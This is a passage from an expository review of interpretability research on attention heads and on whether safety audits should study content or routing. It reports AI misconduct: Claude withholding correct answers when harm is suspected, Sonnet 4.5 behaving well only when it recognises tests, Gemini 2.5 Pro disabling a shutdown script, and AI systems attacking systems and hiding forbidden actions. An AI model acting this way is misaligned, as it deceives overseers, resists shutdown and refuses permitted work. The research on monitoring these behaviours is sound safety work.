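Option B scores 3.9 and option A scores −1.2. With this gap of 5.1, softmax gives B about 99.4% of the attention. Without a request for an answer, only the bias terms in the table would remain. The scores would be 0.9 for B and 0 for A, and B would still get about 71%. So this head always attends more to the correct answer, and does so much more strongly when the context requests an answer.

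This explains the scores, but the attention weight on each position also depends on the scores of the other positions. To explain why a head attended to B, one may need to know what lowered the other positions' scores. The negative terms contain this information, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important ones and had to look for them by hand.

A large model has far too many heads to inspect them all, so researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge in the graph. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading for each one. For an edge from a source feature at position $p_s$ to a target feature one layer later at position $p_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

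$$a_s a_t \left(v_t^T O_h V_h v_s\right) \cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions. The bracket measures how far the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and the last factor is how much the head attended from one position to the other. A head with the right OV circuit therefore gets a low loading if it attended elsewhere.

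The formula works only for neighbouring layers. If two features are many layers apart, information can travel between them through chains of attention heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. But they lost the linear treatment of MLPs that transcoders had provided, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

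### How Claude picks an answer

On the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carried the information about option B. The largest terms in their scores paired "correct answer" features on the options with features at the final position that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The bias also favoured correct answers, as in the invented example. Kamath and colleagues then turned the "correct answer" feature down on option B and up on a wrong option, and report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

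The study made less progress on how the model works out which answer is correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features from the question, but error nodes hid the details. The study therefore explains how the model selects an answer it has already marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks that answer.

Even this partial explanation helped with a problem closer to safety. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, but the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong one. This suggests that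 the errors arose when those heads selected an answer, rather than because the model failed to identify the right one or a late layer flipped a correct choice.

QK attribution showed that the interference came from a query-side feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary conversations when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. The feature lowered the attention score wherever "harm detection" features were active. It barely interacted with the "correct answer" features, which the researchers had expected it to work against. In one of these heads, its interaction with the "harm detection" features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Turning down the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and doing so only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked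 equally well.

This shows what routing methods can add. A content method could have found that the model still represented the right answer and had detected the harmful intent, but not how detecting the intent stopped the model from using the answer. The mechanism also suggests that the behaviour is less calculated than it might seem. A model that deliberately withheld the right answers would score close to zero on two-option questions, whereas 48.1% is roughly what guessing would give.

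The explanation is still incomplete, because turning down the "harm detection" feature on the correct answer should also have solved the problem but did so inconsistently. Turning it up on the wrong answer worked better and restored accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers.

### Checking an answer without computing it

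Tracing attention can also overturn the obvious explanation. For the banana prompt from the first section, that explanation was that Claude retrieves the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues worked backwards from the answer and arrived at a different mechanism.

The answer "Yes" depended on a "correct answer" feature, which depended on a feature for plausible properties of things. When "red" replaced "yellow", the answer "No" depended on a feature for false statements about equalities, which depended on the "discordant statement" feature. Tracing one step further back no longer seemed to explain why the answers differed, because both chains led to similar features on the word "banana", many of them generic features for nouns.

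The information travelled through different heads in the two cases: concordance heads, which respond to a match, or discordance heads, which respond to a clash. QK attribution showed that pairing "yellow" at the colour word with "banana" at the earlier position raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the opposite. The comparison therefore happens inside the QK circuits, and the model can complete it without representing "the right answer is yellow" as a separate step.

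The steering experiment that flipped "Yes" to "No" supports this account, because it made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more. Scaling the output of even one such head could also flip the answer. Changing a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a claim, and that every check must pass for the model to accept it, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. People can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product.

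The same heads also appeared on the prompt "18+5=23?". The model seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and check this against the 5 in the question, again with no clear sign that it had computed the sum first. An auditor who planned to catch a model's errors by comparing its output with the answer it had computed internally might find no internal answer to compare on questions like these.

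The study leaves open what else these heads can check and exactly which information their OV circuits turn into a verdict.

### Other ways to explain attention

QK attribution needs SAEs for every layer, and somebody has to train them. Several other methods get their building blocks from the model's own weights. Attention-causal communication (ACC), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which a head would not have attended where it did. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe an improved version called ACC++. It starts by splitting the head's query-key matrix into separate channels with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

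$$s_{qk} = \sum_m \sigma_m \left(x_q^T u_m\right)\left(v_m^T x_k\right)$$

Each channel $m$ pairs a direction $u_m$ at the query position with a direction $v_m$ at the key position, with strength $\sigma_m$. The residual stream is a sum of everything earlier components wrote, so ACC++ treats each combination of one component and one channel as a possible signal. It estimates how much each signal raised the final attention weight, then removes signals in order, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. The procedure then repeats for the heads that sent those signals.

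The original ACC replaced softmax with a linear approximation, so it included many signals that made no real difference. With ACC++, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 7,086 connections to 215 on a task where the model must finish sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Interpreting the connections is harder than tracing them. When a language model wrote a description of each signal, 63% of the descriptions passed a lenient test in GPT-2 small, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. To pass, a description only had to fit the signal's strongest examples more often than it fitted random text.

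In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) also use a single run of the model to divide the credit for an output among the query, key and value inputs of each head. On the same task in GPT-2 small, their method recovered the three known cases of composition and the type of each. They haven't tested it on other tasks.

Contrastive covariances are closer to probing. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a feature they suspect a head is using and collect keys that match the query on that feature, and others that don't. They then compute

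$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^T \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^T \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

where $q$ and $k$ are query and key vectors. If the two groups differ in nothing else, the difference isolates what the feature contributes, and singular value decomposition yields its directions on both sides. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of the five categories tested (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) needed only one direction. Swapping these components between a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention from one to the other, though not all of it, so the head was also using something that the researchers hadn't looked for. As with a probe, someone has to name the feature in advance.

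Another approach is to simplify attention before trying to explain it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every connection between two positions, then continue training the model to close as many gates as possible without noticeably worsening its predictions. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The remaining attention was easier to trace. Accounting for 90% of a typical edge in GPT-2's attribution graphs required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions.

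Draye and colleagues also studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which resembles a French example from Kamath and colleagues. In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carried most of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues say their results agree with the earlier study, but the agreement is loose, because the "opposite" features acted on the query side in Claude and on the key side in the sparse GPT-2.

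This approach changes the model, which is a problem for safety work. The sparse OLMo does about as well as the original on average text and a set of benchmarks, but a rare or hidden behaviour could disappear, or start working differently, without affecting either measure. An auditor would then have a clear explanation of the sparse model, but it would be wrong about that behaviour in the original. This matters less if a developer plans to deploy the sparse version.

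Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) trains a substitute for each attention layer and leaves the original model unchanged. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 much simpler ones, of which only 128 are active on any token. Each writes in a single direction, so its function is often easy to describe. On the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

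Lorsa shows what attention moves better than it explains why. Large groups of the new heads share one QK circuit, because performance dropped when He and colleagues tried to simplify the QK side as well. They also looked for heads linked through query- or key-composition but found none. These kinds of composition change where a head attends, so their absence is a serious gap for anyone who wants to trace routing.

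### Do the mechanisms predict new inputs?

Most of the evidence so far comes from interventions. If steering two features flips the answer to the banana question, the mechanism was probably at work on that prompt. This supports the claim that behaviour depends on what the model uses, but it gives much less support to the claim that mechanisms predict what a model will do on untested inputs. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses clearly different circuits for the same sentence-completion task depending on the order of the names, so a mechanism traced on one prompt may not be the one the model uses on the next.

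Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tested prediction most directly. They turned the query-key interactions in GPT-2 small into explicit rules, such as "this feature becomes active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier", and used the rules to predict whether a feature would be active on held-out text. The predictions were fairly good in early layers and got worse in later ones. Describing a typical feature well took around 100 rules. The test was fairly easy, because it compared passages where a feature was strongest with passages where it was completely inactive.

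Some of the rules would have been hard to find by reading examples. One feature is active at the end of web addresses unless the word "twitter" appears, because "twitter" draws attention away. A list of the passages that most activate this feature would not show the exception. When the researchers edited passages to include words that trigger such exceptions, the features became weaker, as the rules implied.

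Lee and colleagues report a smaller success of the same sort. Some attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B find which box an object is in partly from the order in which the objects were listed. The researchers found directions for this order using some objects, and those directions still shifted attention when the question was about other objects.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in which attributions were correct for each example but didn't reveal the rule an attention head followed. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links the two tokens that make up a year, so that in 1776 it attends from "776" back to "1". QK attribution on individual examples matched this description and gave no reason to think the head treated any year from 1000 to 1999 differently. But when the researchers tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

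The results were better for another head, which Luger and colleagues suspected attends from a place to whatever doesn't belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in a particular country when one wasn't. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, which would happen about 20% of the time by chance. But they got the idea from experimenting with sentences, and used QK analysis afterwards to explain the pattern.

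QK attribution did produce a prediction for the same head in a passage about a trip to Zambia, where the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written onto the "a". If the mismatch between the two countries mattered, replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia should remove the attention. The attention did fall, from 0.87 to 0.08. But when each of the other 51 African countries replaced Ivory Coast, it fell to a median of 0.27, so most of the drop happened even when the mismatch remained. Something about Ivory Coast in particular is still unexplained.

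*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, tests a prediction of the multiple-choice mechanism. The model can attend only to earlier text, so when the question comes after the options, it can't yet determine which option is correct as it processes them. A "correct answer" feature on the options therefore can't explain how it chooses an answer in that format. Yet Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 91.8% on a set of easy science questions with the question last, compared with 98.6% with the question first, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both formats.

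This doesn't refute the finding about Claude. The post only identifies which heads in Llama models contribute directly to the output, and the same heads could be responding to different features in the two formats. Luger and colleagues also found that one of Claude's answer-selecting heads has a broader function than the original study suggested: it copies whatever content is relevant to what the model is about to say, and none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Still, someone who had taken the "correct answer" feature for the whole mechanism would have wrongly expected the model to fail when the question came last.

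For safety, the most promising attempt at prediction comes from the study of harmful intent. After finding that "refuse and redirect" suppresses attention to harmful phrases, the researchers searched the same heads for other features it suppresses. They found one for users listing medical symptoms, and Claude does tend to recommend a doctor rather than give a diagnosis. They found a similar pattern for requests for help with fraud, such as writing a fake invoice. In both cases, a mechanism discovered on quiz questions led the researchers to a different kind of withholding. However, anyone who had used the model might already have known about these behaviours, and the researchers don't report how often such a search turns up features unrelated to withholding.

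## The case against choosing between them

Content methods can read information that a model never uses, and routing methods can trace a mechanism that holds on one prompt but fails on another. Some researchers conclude that safety work shouldn't choose between the two targets. Some of them argue that the targets depend on each other, so a method aimed at only one will get even that one wrong. Others argue, more practically, that an auditor has a particular problem and should use whatever solves it.

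### Features of the activations or features of the model

Routing methods depend on content. QK attribution explains an attention score as a sum over pairs of features, so researchers have to find the features first, and the wrong features will produce a wrong explanation.

The dependence in the other direction is less obvious. Researchers usually train an SAE on the activations of one layer, with a loss that rewards a sparse, accurate description of those activations. The loss does not measure what later layers do with them. Critics argue that the resulting features are therefore patterns in the activations, not the units in which the model computes.

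Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but its computation doesn't use the relationship between them. Its activations are transformations of its inputs, so they will also contain a curve, and a good description of the activations will include it. A researcher could spend months explaining a pattern that comes from the data and that the model doesn't use.

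An SAE can also merge concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Let each colour and each shape have its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, so that the activation for a blue square is "blue" plus "square". An SAE with four features, also of length 1, can reconstruct every object perfectly in two ways. If it learns the two colours and two shapes, a blue square activates two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. If it learns one feature per object, a blue square activates a single feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Because both solutions reconstruct perfectly, the sparsity penalty favours the lower total whatever its weight, so the SAE learns "blue square", which is not a unit the model computes with. Turning down "blue square" to remove blue from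 the model's activations would then leave blue circles unchanged.

Activations alone also don't show which directions matter in an intermediate computation. An MLP can approximate $x^2$ with a weighted sum of ten neurons, each of which computes a simple bent line. Later layers use only that sum, which corresponds to one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and finding that direction requires looking at the weights that read from the neurons. In a large model, thousands of such computations could overlap in one layer, and an SAE might return many features that look roughly interpretable without isolating the directions that later layers use.

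Researchers test SAE features by steering, which weeds out the ones with no effect. Defenders of SAEs can cite this in reply, but "blue square" would pass the test, since adding it would make the model behave as if it had seen a blue square. A better reply is that researchers can give the method more information. Transcoders already do this for a single MLP layer, and other variants train on several layers at once or penalise the number of connections between features. These should help, though it isn't clear that any of them handles all three examples.

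A researcher who starts from mechanisms alone, by decomposing the weights instead of the activations, still ends up needing content. The weights contain everything the model is able to do, but they don't come with meanings. Someone could know every weight in a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe, because that depends on what A and B are.

All three examples are invented, and how often real models resemble them is an empirical question. One result discussed earlier is consistent with the worry. When Tiwari and colleagues broke a truth probe into SAE features, only about 12% of the features that best matched the probe were also among those that mattered most to the model's answers.

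### Ranking features by where they lead

If this argument is right, knowing where a feature leads should help researchers choose between features that look alike. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this idea by asking Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature that mattered from groups of similar ones.

They measured connections with TWERA, a statistic based on the virtual weight between two features, which is how strongly the model's weights connect the first to the second. Many features with strong virtual weights are rarely active together, so TWERA also accounts for how often both are active. Each of the ten groups contained three to five features, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", for example, all three candidates seemed to be about blue. One was a general colour feature, and another fed into features for the red,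 green and blue channels of computer graphics. Suppressing the third, which fed into features for naming the colour, changed the answer from "blue" to "red".

The scores suggest that the connections themselves made the difference, and not simply the extra information. (The score is the right feature's average rank, rescaled, so lower is better.)

| What Claude saw about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
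| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.355 would give the right feature an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The gain is modest, comes from ten groups, and is not evidence of whether the SAE-style features were the right ones to begin with.

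### The Jacobian lens

A more thorough approach defines content by its effects from the start. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Suppose someone makes a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is proportional, so a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

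$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L(s)}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \text{ over prompts and positions } s \geq t$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and $s$ is either position $t$ itself or a later one.

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, in which a matrix $W_U$ turns the final stream into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

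Each token in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction at each layer. The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt combines what an activation generally makes the model likely to say with how the model uses it in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$. It works well near the end of the model, but its results are much less readable in earlier layers, where the model represents the same concepts in different directions.

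Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". With $V$ holding the directions for the two words, they computed how much of each the activation contained, $c = V^{+}h$, and exchanged the two amounts:

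$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, leaving the rest of the activation the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, random swaps of this kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

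Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The model therefore seems to represent the animal before it works out the number of legs.

The most important result for the dispute over targets came from splitting an ordinary probe in two. The researchers built a probe for the unspoken step from average activations, without using the lens. They then separated the part that a few J-lens directions could express, the J-space component, from the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at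 later layers, so even the remainder's effect seemed to depend mostly on the J-space. Most of what the probe captured was therefore information about the concept that had little direct influence on the answer.

The same representation can also feed several computations. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially number words. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or the directions for number words poorly match its own representation of them.

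Gurnee and colleagues compare this with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace they can all read from. In their view, the J-space plays a similar role in a language model: the model can report what is in it, partly control it on request and reason with it, while most of the model's processing happens outside it. They don't claim that models have the brain's architecture. A transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass and no obviously separate input processors. They also take no position on whether models have experiences.

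For an auditor, the analogy matters mainly because it implies that the J-space has limits. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, and some behaviour doesn't depend on it. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that didn't belong. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width, but the character count appeared in the J-lens only when a question required it. If a model had learned a harmful habit well enough to carry it out automatically, the J-lens might show nothing unusual.

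The lens also leaves much of routing unexplained. It can show that the model uses "spider", but not which heads carried it or why they attended where they did. Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they froze the attention patterns while computing the Jacobians. This suggests that the lens mostly captures what happens to information along existing routes, rather than how that information affects which routes are chosen. It might therefore miss a cause like the one in Sun and colleagues' persuasion study, where a persuasive passage altered the keys of the answer options and made a head attend to the wrong option.

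The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. An improved version, the J++ lens, reduces some of the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, explain that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. They also change the rule for passing credit backwards through the layers and filter out spurious words. The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the basic lens.

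### Choosing by task

The J-lens supports the view that the two targets depend on each other. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that debates about targets are mostly a distraction. The team originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now advises researchers to start from a specific safety problem, find a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

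The team pivoted partly out of disappointment. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but learned little from this about what SAEs were good for and much more from testing them on practical tasks. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than simple probes and steering vectors when researchers already know the concept they want. The team also pivoted because newer models show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests or exploiting flaws in how their work is scored.

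The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on existing tests for misaligned behaviour. This was largely due to evaluation awareness, since the model often recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. This required no account of how the model recognised a test, and SAEs did no better than this one pair of prompts. The DeepMind team notes that the subtracted vector might have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour directly. The team doesn't think this happened, but ruling it out would take a better understanding of the vector than the method provides.

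Sometimes the simplest way to explain and predict a model's behaviour doesn't involve its internals, and so needs neither a content method nor a routing method. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, as their explanation predicted.

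The team still supports both kinds of tool. It backs probes and steering, SAEs for finding hidden goals, and investigations into why a model did something alarming. It also says attribution graphs should be standard for anyone who can generate them easily, and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's components and their interactions, but now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This became more urgent as AI systems did more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI shares this concern, and has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also became more urgent because Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and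 tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

Anthropic's new priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise. Content methods suit the first. The second often means finding which part of the context drove a decision, which is a routing question. So even a team that chooses its methods by task needs both. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly to check its findings at the end, whereas DeepMind wants researchers to look for such a task within about two weeks.

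### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving a personal view. Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao also thinks a fix is more likely to keep working on very different future models if somebody knows why it works, and that otherwise it may fail without warning.

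The DeepMind team says that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. Gao disagrees, and proposes replacing parts of a model with what an explanation predicts for them and checking whether the model's performance suffers. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though it also shows how far away full understanding is.

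Researchers have made progress on weaker tests. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in models trained from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison favours the newer work. Gao expects the technique could be extended to existing models.

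One commenter objected that no person could fully understand a model, even in principle, because answering any question about it with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The commenter asked how ambitious researchers differ from pragmatists if they settle for well-supported explanations. Another commenter gave what seems a better argument for ambition. If developers use a simple internal signal to improve a model, they create pressure for the model to hide whatever the signal detects. Understanding the cause of a problem would let them correct it directly, and that correction might be harder to evade.

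*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, training an AI system to understand the model for us. In one version, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a few concepts, and a decoder has to predict the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. This avoids one fault of ordinary SAEs, because training favours concepts that help predict behaviour. However, the encoder could still choose concepts that only correlate with the real cause. Training the system to predict the results of interventions, which the post also suggests, would guard against this better.

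Two leading labs have taken a pragmatic turn, but most of the field may not have followed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30–60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, while Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page estimates 100–200 for reverse engineering.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers who favour content, researchers who favour routing and those who refuse to choose disagree on several questions that experiments could answer.

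One question is whether researchers can interpret the content of a model's representations without also knowing its connections. Researchers could build a model with a known mechanism and ask two teams to predict the effects of interventions on it. One team would get only the activations, and the other would also get the connections. If the first team did equally well, the argument about features of the activations would matter little in practice. The results from the J-lens and from TWERA suggest that the second team would predict better, but TWERA's advantage was small.

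Another question is whether routing explanations hold for inputs that nobody has traced. To test this, researchers should write down what a mechanism implies for new prompts before running them, then compare those predictions with ones from a probe and from someone who has only read transcripts. Without that comparison, a correct prediction may show only that the behaviour was easy to guess.

Pragmatists and defenders of full understanding disagree about how long partial understanding lasts. Developers could test this by following one monitoring method through several generations of models, including models trained against its signal, and recording whether it fails and whether they had any warning. If Gao's argument is right, monitors based on a known mechanism will last longer or at least fail more visibly. If probes that developers can easily refit for each model hold up just as well, there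 is much less reason to work out the mechanism.

Internals may also add little to what an auditor can learn from transcripts and experiments with prompts, as in the Gemini case. Researchers could test this by giving the same investigation to auditors with and without internal tools, and repeating it as models do more of their reasoning silently. If Lindsey is right about where models are heading, the advantage of having internal tools should grow each time.

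## In-context learning: what each kind of method has explained

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will usually answer "Yellow" without being told that the task is to name colours. Researchers have studied this ability with both content and routing methods for several years, so it is a good case for comparing them.

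In-context learning also matters for safety, because a deployed model gets its instructions, its role and often its goal through the prompt, and many attacks work through the prompt too. Developers would like to know how text in the prompt produces the model's behavior. So far, almost all the evidence comes from harmless tasks, such as copying names and finding opposites, so it is still an assumption that roles and goals work the same way.

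### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning repeats earlier patterns. If a prompt contains "A B" and later "A", the model predicts "B". This takes two attention heads in different layers.

Suppose the prompt contains A B and, later, a second A. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at B now encodes "preceded by A". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches keys that encode "preceded by A". The head therefore attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B into the residual stream at the second A, which makes B more likely as the next token.

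This is key-composition. As Barez and colleagues point out, the induction head can't work alone. Without the previous-token head, nothing in the residual stream at B would connect B with A.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, this measure improved when induction heads appeared during training, and removing the heads made it worse.

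Olsson and colleagues had a weaker case for large models. MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse, so the researchers could not read the mechanism directly. They instead identified induction heads by their copying behaviour, then looked for signs that the same heads did more than copy.

### Induction in Claude

Kamath and colleagues later used QK attribution to study the mechanism in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and they wanted to know why it attends back to "Sally" in the first sentence.

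They found both steps of the textbook circuit, but the heads also use information about what the words mean. In the early step, heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" and write a "last token was Aunt" feature onto "Sally". Their attention scores come mostly from pairing "first name" features on "Sally" with features on "Aunt" that respond to titles before a name, including "Mr." In the later step, heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", partly because they attend to names in general and partly because they attend to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

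The researchers then turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of the important heads. The model stopped copying the name completely and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The OV circuits could still have copied "Sally", since their input was unchanged. The model failed to use the name because the heads no longer attended to it. A probe for the name on that token would probably have given much the same reading with and without the intervention, so it could not have explained the difference in output.

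A head can also match on several kinds of feature at once. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features on the query side pair with "token after Mary" features on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features pair with each other. Pairings between these two groups contribute little, so the head adds up two independent kinds of match. Kamath and colleagues call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification", because they saw several other pairs contribute too.

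Luger and colleagues found heads in the same model that match much more loosely. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers perform what they call fuzzy induction. In one passage of verse, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The largest term in its attention score pairs a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in literal induction, so only the QK circuit's matching is fuzzy.

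Other fuzzy heads match words with their translations or their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. These heads give some support to the old claim that induction does more than repeat strings. Routing methods can also identify which feature determines what the model copies. A content method might well have found a feature for the "ee" sound, but it would have been one of many active features, with nothing to indicate that it had this role. The evidence for each head is still only a handful of examples, and the verse head has attributions but no steering experiment like the one on "Sally".

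### Which attribute belongs to which entity

Kamath and colleagues did not resolve what role position plays. If a story mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title, but a feature for titles can't determine which title is the most recent.

Research on binding, which is how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, suggests that position matters a good deal. Suppose a prompt says that the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z, then asks where the jam is. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that language models solve such problems in more than one way. A model can use content and look for the box mentioned with the jam, or use order and look for the second box because the jam was the second object.

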